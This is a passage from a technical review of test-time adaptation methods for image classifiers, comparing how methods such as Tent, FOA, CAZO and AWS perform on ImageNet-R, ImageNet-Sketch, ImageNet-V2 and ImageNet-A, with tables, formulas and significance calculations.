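| Tent | 42.1 (+5.9) | 62.2 (+2.7) |
| SAR | 42.9 (+6.7) | 62.2 (+2.7) |
| ZeroSIAM | – | 63.5 (+4.0) |
| ETA | 44.5 (+8.3) | 65.6 (+6.1) |
| SPA | – | 65.7 (+6.2) |
| DeYO | 45.5 (+9.3) | 65.9 (+6.4) |
| CMF | 46.0 (+9.8) | 66.2 (+6.7) |

NEO (2025) keeps a running mean of the features that enter the final classifier and subtracts it from the features in each batch. It needs no gradients and works with any normalisation layer. On ResNet-50, it comes within 0.6 points of BN adaptation. ZeroSIAM (2026) minimises the entropy of predictions that pass through a small extra module. To prevent the model from collapsing, it also keeps these predictions close to those made without the module.

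On ResNet-50, each method that changes the BN statistics or the weights gained between a fifth and a third as much on ImageNet-R as on ImageNet-C at severity 5. BN adaptation gained 3.4 points on ImageNet-R and 13.5 on ImageNet-C, and CMF gained 9.8 and 30.9. The methods rank in almost the same order on both test sets. On ViT-B/16, the ImageNet-R gains of CMF, ETA and SPA were about half of their ImageNet-C gains or somewhat less. The proportion is higher than on ResNet-50 mainly because corruption harms ViT-B/16 less.

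Choosing which images to learn from improves accuracy. ETA, which is Tent with two filters, beat Tent by 2.4 points on ResNet-50 and 3.4 on ViT-B/16, even though the arithmetic of its redundancy test is awkward with 200 classes. DeYO's patch-shuffling test should suit renditions, where texture is misleading, but DeYO beat ETA by only 1.0 point on ResNet-50 and 0.3 on ViT-B/16. CMF, which has a filter much like ETA's, did slightly better than DeYO.

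Tent and DeYO collapsed with ViT-B/16 on the fog images of ImageNet-C. Neither collapsed on ImageNet-R, where SHOT-IM was the only method to lose more than 0.2 points.

### Why SHOT-IM fell on ViT-B/16

SHOT-IM's early updates improved accuracy, but later updates more than reversed the gain. Sreeram and colleagues also ran the methods with a limit on total computing time, after which the model stayed fixed for the remaining images. When the limit stopped SHOT-IM after 16 of the 468 batches, ViT-B/16 averaged 64.9% over the whole test set, 5.4 points above the unadapted model. The average fell to 58.7% with a limit eight times as long, enough for roughly 130 updates, and to 52.7% when updates continued to the end.

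The 800 absent classes may have deepened ViT-B/16's fall on ImageNet-R, but they can't be the whole cause. If the loss covers all 1,000 outputs, every update puts some pressure on the model to predict classes that do not occur, and the harm could build up over hundreds of batches. But the same method gained 5.2 points on the same images with ResNet-50. It also made ViT-B/16 about three points worse on each of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2, which contain all 1,000 classes.

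SHOT-IM also changes far more parameters than Tent, SAR and ETA, which adjust only the normalisation layers, but it does so on ResNet-50 too. Updating a whole transformer is also not necessarily harmful. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues adapted a small vision transformer to ImageNet-C with a different loss, and updating all its weights gave a lower mCE (43.5) than updating only the scale and shift parameters (51.8).

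SHOT-IM's default learning rate may be too high for ViT-B/16, so that the weights drift further with every batch. This explanation fits all of these results, but it is conjecture. A run with a lower rate would test it, and a run with the loss restricted to the outputs for ImageNet-R's 200 classes would show how much the absent classes contribute.

### Robust pseudo-labelling and repeated passes

Rusak and colleagues asked how far a model can get by learning from its own predictions if it may go through the test images several times. Their preferred method, robust pseudo-labelling, takes the model's most probable class as the label and trains the model towards it. The usual loss for this is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability of the pseudo-label. They replace it with the generalised cross-entropy

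ℓ = (1 − p^q) / q

where q is a constant between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss approaches −ln p. At q = 1 it is simply 1 − p.

With cross-entropy, the gradient on the pseudo-label's score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the pseudo-label's probability, so the least certain pseudo-labels have the most influence. The generalised loss changes this magnitude to p^q (1 − p). With q = 0.8, it falls from 0.90 to 0.14 for a pseudo-label with a probability of 0.1, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 for one with a probability of 0.9. Because this already reduces the influence of uncertain pseudo-labels, the method needs no threshold for discarding images. On the development corruptions of ImageNet-C, a threshold of 0.5 made almost no difference and a threshold of 0.9 made the result worse.

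As in Tent, adaptation recomputes the BN statistics and updates only the scale and shift parameters of the BN layers. Rusak and colleagues chose the learning rate and the number of passes on the four development corruptions, then used these settings on ImageNet-R without further tuning. The number of passes matters because both robust pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation collapse if they run for too long.

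ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 45.9% with robust pseudo-labelling and to 43.9% with entropy minimisation. The entropy minimisation result is only 1.8 points above what Tent reached in a single pass with default settings. CMF reached 46.0% in a single pass, so a gain of this size does not require repeated passes over the test set.

Adaptation still helped their largest model, EfficientNet-L2, which has 480 million parameters and was trained on 300 million images in addition to ImageNet. It scored 76.5% without adaptation, 80.3% with entropy minimisation and 82.6% with robust pseudo-labelling. Robust pseudo-labelling achieved its 6.1-point gain in a single pass, because more passes would have taken too much computation. That gain removed about a quarter of the model's errors, whereas ResNet-50's gain of 9.7 points removed 15%.

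Most of the 82.6% still comes from the model and its training data, since EfficientNet-L2 was 40 points ahead of ResNet-50 before any adaptation. Renditions may also be familiar to such a model. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this possibility for a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram images, which scored 75.8%, compared with 42.5% for the same network trained only on ImageNet. Instagram contains plenty of artwork, so ImageNet-R may hardly be a distribution shift for that model.

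### Gains by style

ImageNet-R does not separate its styles, so the averages can't show which ones benefit. Rusak and colleagues built a test set that can. ImageNet-D takes images in six styles from an existing collection called DomainNet and matches 164 of its classes to 463 ImageNet classes. The matching is generous: for a picture labelled "bird", any of ImageNet's 39 bird classes counts as correct. They adapted each model to one style at a time (accuracy in percent):

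| Style | ResNet-50, unadapted | ResNet-50, adapted | EfficientNet-L2, unadapted | EfficientNet-L2, adapted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Photographs | 59.9 | 62.7 | 70.8 | 72.1 |
| Paintings | 34.9 | 42.2 | 57.3 | 59.1 |
| Clip art | 24.0 | 36.4 | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| Sketches | 18.0 | 27.0 | 43.6 | 48.5 |
| Infographics | 10.4 | 14.9 | 22.1 | 5.7 |
| Quick doodles | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

ResNet-50 gained most on clip art, at 12.4 points, followed by sketches at 9.0 and paintings at 7.3. On ImageNet-R, where all styles arrive mixed together, it gained 9.7 points. The labels differ too much for a close comparison, but the gains on single styles are not clearly larger, as they should be if mixing were the main obstacle.

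The unadapted ResNet-50 often predicts the medium instead of the object. It uses the ImageNet classes "comic book" for clip art and paintings, "envelope" for sketches and "website" for infographics. Training on these predictions reinforces them, which may be one reason adaptation fails on the hardest styles. Rusak and colleagues suspect that the pseudo-labels are poor when accuracy starts very low. That is consistent with the doodle results, but it does not explain why EfficientNet-L2 lost 16 points on infographics while ResNet-50, which started with half the accuracy, gained 4.5.

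### Whether these gains are modest

BN adaptation recovers 3 to 4 of the 56 points that ResNet-50 loses on renditions, which is a modest gain. The 2.7-point gains from Tent and SAR on ViT-B/16 are also modest. ETA, DeYO, CMF and robust pseudo-labelling add 8 to 10 points to ResNet-50, and whether that is modest depends on what it is compared with.

These gains are small compared with those on ImageNet-C. CMF recovers just over half of the accuracy that ResNet-50 loses to severe corruption, but less than a fifth of what it loses on renditions. After adaptation, the model still misclassifies more than half of the images in ImageNet-R.

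CMF adds 9.8 points on ImageNet-R to an already trained model, without labels or retraining. This is a substantial gain compared with other ways to improve the same model. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, replacing ResNet-50 with the much larger ResNet-152 added 5.2 points, and pretraining on ten times as much labelled data added 1.1. Their best training recipe for ResNet-50, DeepAugment with AugMix, added 10.7.

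## ImageNet-Sketch: gains and collapses on black-and-white drawings

ImageNet-Sketch contains about 50,900 black-and-white drawings, roughly 50 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) and built it to match the ImageNet validation set in classes and size. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, limited the results to black-and-white images, and removed wrong images by hand. If fewer than 50 drawings of a class remained, they added flipped and rotated copies.

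ImageNet-Sketch is meant to test whether a classifier recognises an object's overall structure. Networks can often classify a photograph from colour and texture, which are visible in any small patch, or from the background. For example, a network can tell a tortoise from a sea turtle by the shape of the shell, but in most photographs it could also use the presence of sand or water. A line drawing has no colour, little texture and often no background.

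The lack of colour probably matters least. When Wang, Ge and colleagues removed the colour from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell only from about 92% to 87.7%. The number of similar classes seems to matter more. Xu and colleagues found that an unadapted ViT-B/16 recognised 74.0% of the sketches in ImageNet-R but only 44.9% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet-R includes some of the same drawings but covers only 200 classes. The other 800 classes in ImageNet-Sketch include many more breeds of dog, and a drawing may omit the coat that distinguishes one breed from another.

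### Gains on a supervised ViT-B/16

ImageNet-Sketch has the same classes as ImageNet-C and about as many images as one of its test streams, so the two are easier to compare than ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. The table shows results for ViT-B/16 with batches of 64. Those for ActMAD and DOME come from Xu and colleagues, and the rest from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation*. Accuracy is in percent and gains are in points:

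| Method | Accuracy on Sketch | Gain on Sketch | Gain on ImageNet-C, severity 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unadapted | 44.9 | – | – |
| LAME | 44.4 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| ActMAD | 46.2 | 1.3 | 10.8 |
| T3A | 48.3 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| SAR | 48.7 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| Tent | 49.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| FOA | 49.6 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| DeYO | 49.8 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| CoTTA | 50.0 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| CAZO | 50.9 | 6.0 | 13.5 |
| DOME | 53.9 | 9.0 | 11.2 |

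CoTTA trains all of the model's weights so that its predictions match those of a "teacher", a copy whose weights are a moving average of the model's. It also resets a random 1% of the weights to their original values at each step. ActMAD adjusts the model so that the statistics of its internal features match those it produces on ordinary images.

Most methods gain less accuracy on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch than on the corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C, even though the model has more to recover on the drawings. It scores 85.2% on ordinary ImageNet images, and its accuracy is 40 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch and 30 points lower on ImageNet-C. Tent gains about the same on both datasets, but only because its collapse on fog images lowers its ImageNet-C average.

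ActMAD, which matches feature statistics, shows the largest difference between the two test sets, gaining 10.8 points on corrupted photographs and 1.3 on drawings. Noise or blur distorts the features of an object that is still in the photograph, and correcting the feature statistics partly reverses this. On drawings, the same correction makes the features more typical of photographs on average, but it adds no information about which class each drawing shows.

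Adaptation can also make a model's confidence less reliable, even when it improves accuracy. Niu and colleagues, who introduced FOA, measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On ImageNet-Sketch, this error was 7.8 points for FOA, 7.9 for the unadapted model, 16.5 for SAR, 17.9 for CoTTA, 22.8 for Tent and 37.4 for T3A. Tent's error on ImageNet-R was only 7.2. Entropy minimisation makes predictions more confident whether or not they are right, and about half of the predictions on ImageNet-Sketch are still wrong. FOA's low calibration error is a reason to choose it, beyond its accuracy, for users who rely on the model's confidence.

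All these results are for a vision transformer. For ResNet-50, a rough guide is its nine-point gain from robust pseudo-labelling on the sketches in ImageNet-D. That result doesn't show how much of the gain came from recomputing the BN statistics, and it is weak evidence of how Tent, EATA or SAR would perform on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-Sketch. EATA's result on ViT-B/16 is also missing, because Zhang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-C but not on ImageNet-Sketch.

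### How FOA adapts without gradients

FOA adds three input vectors, called prompts, to ViT-B/16. Each prompt has 768 numbers, so FOA adjusts 2,304 values.

1. It draws 28 candidate sets of prompts from a normal distribution.
2. It runs the batch through the model once for each candidate and records the classification token after every layer.
3. It shifts the final tokens towards the average for ordinary images and computes the predictions.
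4. It scores each candidate and moves the normal distribution towards the better ones. The predictions of the best candidate count towards the reported accuracy.

The score, for which lower is better, is

L = Σ H(x) + λ Σ (‖μᵢ − μᵢˢ‖ + ‖σᵢ − σᵢˢ‖)

The first sum adds the entropies H(x) of the predictions in the batch. For each layer i, the second sum compares the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of the batch's classification tokens with the values for ordinary images, marked s. The constant λ balances the two sums and is 0.4 for ImageNet-Sketch.

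The shift in step 3 adds the same vector to the final token of every image. This vector is the average token of ordinary images minus a running average for the test images. Suppose the tokens have two dimensions, two classes lie in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and drawing style adds (0, 1.5) to every token. A drawing of the first class then has the token (1, 1.5), which points more towards the second class. If the test set contains the usual mix of classes, the two averages differ by exactly (0, 1.5), and the shift restores (1, 0). The shift can't correct a change that differs from one drawing to the next.

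Niu and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on ImageNet-C at severity 5, where the unadapted model scores 55.5%:

| What FOA uses | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Entropy only | 44.9 |
| Feature statistics only | 63.4 |
| Shift only | 59.1 |
| Entropy and feature statistics | 65.4 |
| All three | 66.3 |

Searching for prompts that only make the model confident lowered accuracy by more than ten points. The feature statistics prevent this drop and provide most of the gain. They also help methods that use gradients. When Niu and colleagues trained the normalisation layers on FOA's score, accuracy reached 70.5%, compared with 59.6% for Tent, which trains the same layers on entropy alone. FOA's advantage over Tent on ImageNet-C therefore comes from the score it optimises. Avoiding gradients mainly saves memory (832 MB against 5,165 MB), but it makes FOA slower, taking 3,386 seconds for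 50,000 images compared with 259 for Tent.

On ImageNet-Sketch, FOA's advantage over Tent almost disappears. Niu and colleagues measured 49.9% accuracy for FOA and 49.1% for Tent. They did not repeat the breakdown of FOA's components on drawings, but ActMAD's small gain suggests that the feature statistics contribute much less there.

CAZO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, also combines entropy with feature statistics and needs no backpropagation. It adjusts a small module inserted into the third layer and estimates the gradient from changes in the loss:

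g = (1/k) Σ [L(θ + εu) − L(θ − εu)] / (2ε) · u

Here θ is the module's parameters, u is a random direction, ε is a small step, and the sum runs over k = 20 directions. Such "zeroth-order" estimates are noisy. CAZO reduces the noise by taking smaller steps along parameters where the loss curves sharply, with the curvature estimated from the size of past gradient estimates. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 62.9% with ordinary random directions to 69.0%. On ImageNet-Sketch, CAZO reached 50.9%, 1.3 points above FOA and 1.9 above Tent in the same experiments. Each image requires 40 passes through the model, so CAZO is about as slow as FOA.

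### One drawing at a time

FOA and CAZO need several images to estimate feature statistics. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave each method a single image at a time and reset the method after each one. In this setting, FOA scored 44.95% on ImageNet-Sketch and CAZO scored 45.9%, compared with 44.89% for the unadapted model. SAR and CoTTA scored slightly below the unadapted model.

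Their own method, ELaTTA, reached 47.7%. It finds the 16 directions in which the final features of training images vary most, then searches along them for the correction that gives a test image the lowest entropy. T3A scored higher, at 48.4%, but the resets may not have taken full effect. T3A builds its classifier from the test images it has already seen, and a reset should erase them, yet its score nearly equals the 48.5% that Niu and colleagues measured without resets.

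### DOME and its style encoder

DOME reached 53.9%, 3.6 points above the 50.3% that Xu and colleagues measured for DeYO. They attribute the improvement to the encoder that describes each image's style. In their ablation, the model reached 49.9% with the same losses but no encoder, about the same as FOA.

As on ImageNet-C, the encoder had seen similar images before the test. Xu and colleagues built it on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, and then trained it to recognise 25 kinds of image, including the sketches in ImageNet-R. ImageNet-R took drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so the encoder had probably seen part of the test set, although without class labels. The result shows that knowing what sketches look like helps a classifier adapt to them, but it is weaker evidence that DOME would do as well on an unfamiliar style.

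### Models trained without labels

Han, Park and colleagues (2025), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models*, asked whether adaptation also works on networks that learned from images without labels. They used three such networks, DINO, MoCo and iBOT, with the ViT-B/16 architecture. These have no classifier, so Han and colleagues averaged the features of the labelled ImageNet training images in each class to get a prototype μ꜀. The probability of class c for an image x with features f(x) is then

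p(c | x) = exp(s · cos(f(x), μ꜀)) / Σ exp(s · cos(f(x), μⱼ))

where the sum runs over all classes j and s is a constant that controls how confident the predictions are. Building the prototypes requires labels but no further training. The resulting classifiers score between 60% and 66% on ordinary ImageNet images. Their accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, in percent, is much lower:

| Method | Supervised ViT | DINO | MoCo | iBOT |
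|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unadapted | 44.9 | 24.3 | 18.3 | 25.0 |
| Tent | 49.1 | 24.4 | 18.3 | 25.1 |
| SAR | 48.7 | 24.5 | 19.0 | 25.1 |
| CoTTA | 50.0 | 25.5 | 11.2 | 26.8 |
| FOA | 54.4 (probably 49.9) | 31.5 | 8.1 | 35.6 |
| AWS | 54.4 | 38.0 | 25.6 | 40.0 |

The 54.4% for FOA on the supervised model is probably a copying error. Han and colleagues list 15 results for the unadapted model and four existing methods on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. Fourteen are identical to those in Niu and colleagues. The exception is FOA on ImageNet-Sketch, which Niu and colleagues report as 49.9% and Han and colleagues as 54.4%, the same as for AWS. The gain for AWS is also uncertain, because Han and colleagues may have measured it on a different supervised ViT. The one they used on ImageNet-C had an accuracy of 44.2% before adaptation, whereas the model of Niu and colleagues scored 55.5%.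 If they also ran AWS on that weaker model for ImageNet-Sketch, 44.9% is the wrong baseline.

Tent and SAR gain less than one point on the self-supervised models. Low starting accuracy can't fully explain this, since Tent improved ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise when only about one in six predictions was right. Han and colleagues point to a weaker link between confidence and correctness: at the same entropy, self-supervised models tend to have a higher loss than the supervised one. The learning rate may also matter. On ImageNet-C, the best rate for Tent on MoCo was the lowest of the four they tried, 0.000001, which leaves the model almost unchanged. If they also used that rate for the drawings, Tent could barely have changed the accuracy.

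FOA gains 7.2 points on DINO and 10.6 on iBOT. Its shift and feature statistics do not depend on the model's predictions, so they can help even when the model's confidence is unreliable. AWS gains more, with 13.7 points on DINO and 15.0 on iBOT. It pulls together the features of images with matching predictions and pushes apart those of images whose lists of likely classes do not overlap. It also keeps the features close to the original model's, while the original and adapted models learn from each other's predictions.

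The exception is MoCo, whose accuracy fell from 18.3% to 11.2% with CoTTA and to 8.1% with FOA. Han and colleagues give only accuracies, so it is unclear whether the predictions collapsed onto a few classes. The same network can adapt to the drawings, since AWS raised its accuracy by 7.3 points. FOA may have failed because of its constant λ, which Niu and colleagues set for a supervised ViT. If MoCo's features are on a smaller scale, the feature statistics carry less weight and entropy dominates the score, as it did when FOA failed on ImageNet-C. A run with a larger λ would test this.

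## ImageNet-V2: no gain on newly collected photographs

ImageNet-V2 consists of ordinary photographs of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the steps that had produced the original validation set. Researchers had compared models on that set for almost a decade, so their models might have become tuned to its images. Testing the models on new photographs from the same source would show whether they were as accurate as reported.

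The ImageNet-V2 team searched Flickr, as the original ImageNet team had, and kept to photographs uploaded in a similar period. Paid online workers then saw grids of 48 images and picked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the fraction who picked it is its selection frequency. The grids also included some of the original validation images, so the old set could be given a selection frequency too.

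Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, each with 10,000 images, ten per class, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand. For the matched-frequency version, they copied each class's distribution of selection frequencies from the validation set. For example, if 40% of the goldfish images in the validation set had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that range.

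| Version | Images chosen | Mean selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Matched frequency | Same distribution as the validation set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Threshold 0.7 | Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Top images | Highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The original validation set had a mean selection frequency of 0.71. ImageNet-V2 usually refers to the matched-frequency version, because only that version was designed to replicate the validation set. ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.1% on the original set to 63.2% on this version, and ViT-B/16's falls from 85.2% to 75.5%.

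### Why accuracy fell

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new photographs were slightly harder. Overfitting to the old test set does not explain the drop well. If researchers had tuned their models to that set, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. Instead, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each additional point of accuracy on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 additional points on the new one.

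They illustrate this with a simple model. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

If the new set has a higher μ and the same σ, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier. For ResNet-50 it falls by 0.37, from 0.71 to 0.34. Subtracting 0.37 from ViT-B/16's value of 1.05 predicts an accuracy of about 75% on ImageNet-V2, close to the measured 75.5%. The same calculation fails for ImageNet-C at severity 5, where it predicts 28% for ViT-B/16 and the measured average is 55.5%, because corruption hurts ResNet-50 much more than ViT-B/16.

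Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found one reason the photographs were harder. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of what share of people would pick an image. Fewer people would pick most Flickr candidates than would pick ImageNet's images, because ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs. If seven of ten workers picked a candidate, its score is therefore more likely to be high by chance than the same score for an ImageNet image. Choosing candidates whose noisy scores match ImageNet's lets in images that fewer people would actually pick.

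In their simplified version of the process, the true frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution for Flickr candidates and Beta(α + 1, β) for ImageNet. With n workers per image, the matched set is a mixture of the two, and ImageNet's share is n/(n + α + β). Adding workers therefore reduces the bias, but some remains with any finite number. For α = β = 2, the mean frequencies are 0.5 for Flickr and 0.6 for ImageNet. Ten workers give an ImageNet share of 71% and a matched-set mean of 0.57, and 40 workers give 91% and 0.59.

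Engstrom and colleagues then collected new judgements from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, whereas ImageNet-V2 had scored slightly higher before. Reweighting ImageNet-V2 to match the new frequencies reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. After correcting statistically for the remaining noise, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the drop were unexplained.

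That estimate depends on the curves they fitted to the frequencies, and they had also changed the workers' pay and entry requirements. However, the bias also appears in the original data. When they repeated the matching with five of the original workers per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14. The correction also lowers the slope from 1.1 to about 1.0, so better models no longer appear to lose less accuracy, but there is still no sign of overfitting.

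Both groups attribute most of the drop to harder photographs, but they differ on whether people find them harder too. Recht and colleagues had collected new images for CIFAR-10 as well, and people did about as well on those as on the old ones, which suggested that only the models have more trouble. Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgements, which suggest that people also find the ImageNet-V2 photographs less clear on average. Photographs may be hard for different reasons, such as a small object or an unusual pose, so adaptation can't correct for them all by recalculating a mean or adjusting a scale for the whole stream.

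### BN adaptation approaches the unadapted model

Schneider and colleagues replaced ResNet-50's BN statistics with those of ImageNet-V2 batches of various sizes, without blending in the training statistics. With small batches, the adapted model was less accurate than the unadapted one. Its accuracy approached the unadapted model's as the batches grew, but did not exceed it. The same happened on the original validation set.

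This is to be expected if the channel means and variances have hardly changed. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on both the training images and ImageNet-V2, and its average over a single image varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean of a batch of n images then typically differs from the true mean by about 0.5/√n, which is 0.25 for four images, 0.06 for 64 and 0.01 for 2,048. Ignoring errors in the variance, an activation of 3 should normalise to +1, but the result typically falls between 0.75 and 1.25 with four images and between 0.94 and 1.06 with 64. As batches grow, the estimates approach the values the model already stored.

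If the channel's true mean had shifted, the means of large batches would converge to a different value, and accuracy could level off at a different point. On ImageNet-R, accuracy levels off about four points above that of the unadapted model.

The evidence is indirect, since small shifts in many channels could cancel out in the final accuracy. Two sets of photographs can also have the same channel means and variances while one contains more hard images. The result therefore doesn't establish that ImageNet-V2 comes from the same distribution as ImageNet, although Schneider and colleagues take it as support for that view. The 13-point drop for ResNet-50 shows that the two datasets differ in some way.

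### Methods that learn from predictions

Methods that update the model's weights do not improve accuracy on ImageNet-V2 either. Sreeram and colleagues used the same untimed, single-pass design for ImageNet-V2 as for ImageNet-R. ResNet-50 scored 63.2% without adaptation and between 62.6% and 63.2% with each of nine methods. ViT-B/16 scored 75.5% without adaptation and between 72.4% and 75.5% with each of ten methods. On ImageNet-R, the best of these methods added 9.8 points to ResNet-50 and 6.7 to ViT-B/16.

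ImageNet-V2 has only 156 full batches of 64 images, but this probably doesn't explain the lack of gain. In one timed experiment on ImageNet-C, the time limit stopped ETA after roughly 140 of the 781 batches, and ResNet-50 classified the remaining images without further updates. Accuracy still averaged 46.9%, compared with 48.4% when ETA ran to the end and 18.2% without adaptation. About 140 updates are therefore enough for a large gain when the data has a shift that adaptation can correct.

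Han and colleagues tested ImageNet-V2 with the same models and methods as ImageNet-Sketch (accuracy in percent):

| Method | Supervised ViT | DINO | MoCo | iBOT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unadapted | 75.4 | 56.9 | 52.8 | 59.1 |
| Tent | 75.2 | 57.0 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| SAR | 75.1 | 57.0 | 54.2 | 59.0 |
| CoTTA | 75.4 | 57.0 | 52.1 | 59.2 |
| FOA | 75.4 | 57.1 | 52.6 | 59.0 |
| AWS | 75.4 | 57.5 | 53.5 | 59.6 |

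No method improved the supervised model on ImageNet-V2. On the three self-supervised models, the only change larger than one point was SAR's 1.4-point gain on MoCo. AWS added 0.5 to 0.7 points to each, compared with 7 to 15 points on drawings. Losses were also much smaller than on drawings, where FOA lowered MoCo's accuracy by ten points. On ImageNet-V2 it lowered it by only 0.2.

AWS's small gains may have little to do with the new photographs. The classifiers for these three models are simple averages of features, so further training might improve them on any ImageNet-like images. Running AWS on the original validation set would test this.

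### How small a gain 10,000 images can reveal

Many of these differences are a few tenths of a point, so sampling error matters. If a model has a true accuracy p on the kind of photograph from which a test set of n images is drawn, its measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 63.2% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.48 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 0.95 points either way. A single corruption in ImageNet-C has five times as many images, so the standard error at the same accuracy is less than half as large.

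The adapted and unadapted models classify the same images. If a sample happens to contain many hard photographs, both scores fall, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of this effect. If the models were tested on separate samples instead, their standard errors would combine to √2 × 0.48, or 0.68 points, and a difference would need to exceed about 1.3 points to be significant at the 5% level.

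A paired comparison uses only the images on which the two models differ in correctness. Let b be the number that only the adapted model gets right and c the number that only the unadapted model gets right. The gain is (b − c)/n, and when it is small its standard error is close to √(b + c)/n. The smallest detectable gain therefore depends on how many images change (gains and errors in points):

| Images on which exactly one model is right | Standard error of the gain | Smallest significant gain | True gain detected in 80% of tests |
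|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

A paired comparison on ImageNet-V2 can detect gains as small as roughly 0.5 to 1 point, depending on how much the method changes the predictions, and could easily detect gains like those on ImageNet-R. It would usually miss a true gain of 0.2 points, so the results can't show that adaptation has exactly zero effect.

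The largest loss on ResNet-50, 0.6 points, corresponds to a net 60 images. It is significant if exactly one of the two models was right on fewer than about 940 images, but that count can't be calculated from the accuracies alone. Sreeram and colleagues have published logs for every batch. If two methods received the same batches, these logs would allow a similar test based on how much the difference in accuracy varies between batches. SAR's gain of 1.4 points on MoCo is too large to be sampling error unless the two versions differed in correctness on about half the images. However, Han and colleagues chose learning rates for the self-supervised models by their error rates, which may have inflated the gain if they used ImageNet-V2 to do so.

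These calculations account only for the choice of photographs. Image order also affects methods that update the model as they process the images, and measuring that effect requires several runs with different orders. The nine methods without a gain are also not nine independent tests, because most of them share the same recomputed BN statistics or a similar entropy loss.

### The cost of adapting when there is nothing to correct

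SHOT-IM's loss of 3.1 points on ViT-B/16 is well beyond sampling error. It would be about five standard errors even if the scores with and without adaptation came from separate sets of images. The loss is also an average over the whole pass, including the early batches, when the model had barely changed. If the loss grew steadily, the model was about six points worse by the end.

Two possible explanations for this loss don't hold on ImageNet-V2. SHOT-IM pushes predictions to spread over all 1,000 classes, which suits this test set as a whole because it has ten images of every class, but doesn't suit ImageNet-R. The unadapted model is right three times out of four, so mostly wrong pseudo-labels can't explain the loss either. The remaining explanation is that the updates themselves harm the model.

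Entropy minimisation has no built-in way to detect that a model needs no correction. An uncertain prediction produces a gradient whether the cause is fog on the lens or a photograph that people also find unclear. In the second case the uncertainty may be justified, and making the model more confident teaches it nothing about the object but still changes weights it uses for every other image. On corrupted images, an early improvement can outweigh this damage, but on ImageNet-V2 there is little improvement to offset it.

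Most methods lose little accuracy. CMF gained about 31 points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and lost at most 0.6 on ImageNet-V2, so a user who expects even occasional corruption of that severity has good reason to leave it on. SHOT-IM with its default settings is a poor choice for ViT-B/16, since it lost about three points on both test sets. However, these tests ran for only 156 batches, and a camera that runs for days would lead to far more updates. On ImageNet-R, SHOT-IM's average accuracy kept falling as the number of updates grew.

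## ImageNet-A: photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built it by adversarial filtering, which meant collecting a large number of candidate images and keeping only those that ResNet-50 misclassified. They wanted to remove photographs that a model can classify from incidental cues, such as the green pasture around a cow. Ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on the usual ImageNet photographs of these 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people score about 90% on ImageNet-A.

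### The selection rule

Like ImageNet-R's classes, ImageNet-A's were chosen to be distinct, so that a mistake would be glaring, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. The dataset leaves out rare classes such as "snow leopard", classes whose appearance had changed since 2012, such as "iPod", and groups that overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb". The photographs were downloaded from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo using users' labels and tags, then filtered in four steps.

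1. Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each photograph. One was fine-tuned on the 200 classes, and the other was the ordinary model with only 200 of its 1,000 outputs in use. A correct answer on any crop removed the photograph.
2. A photograph was also removed if either model gave the correct class a probability above 15%.
3. No more than 15 photographs of any one confusion, such as Persian cats mistaken for lynxes, could remain.
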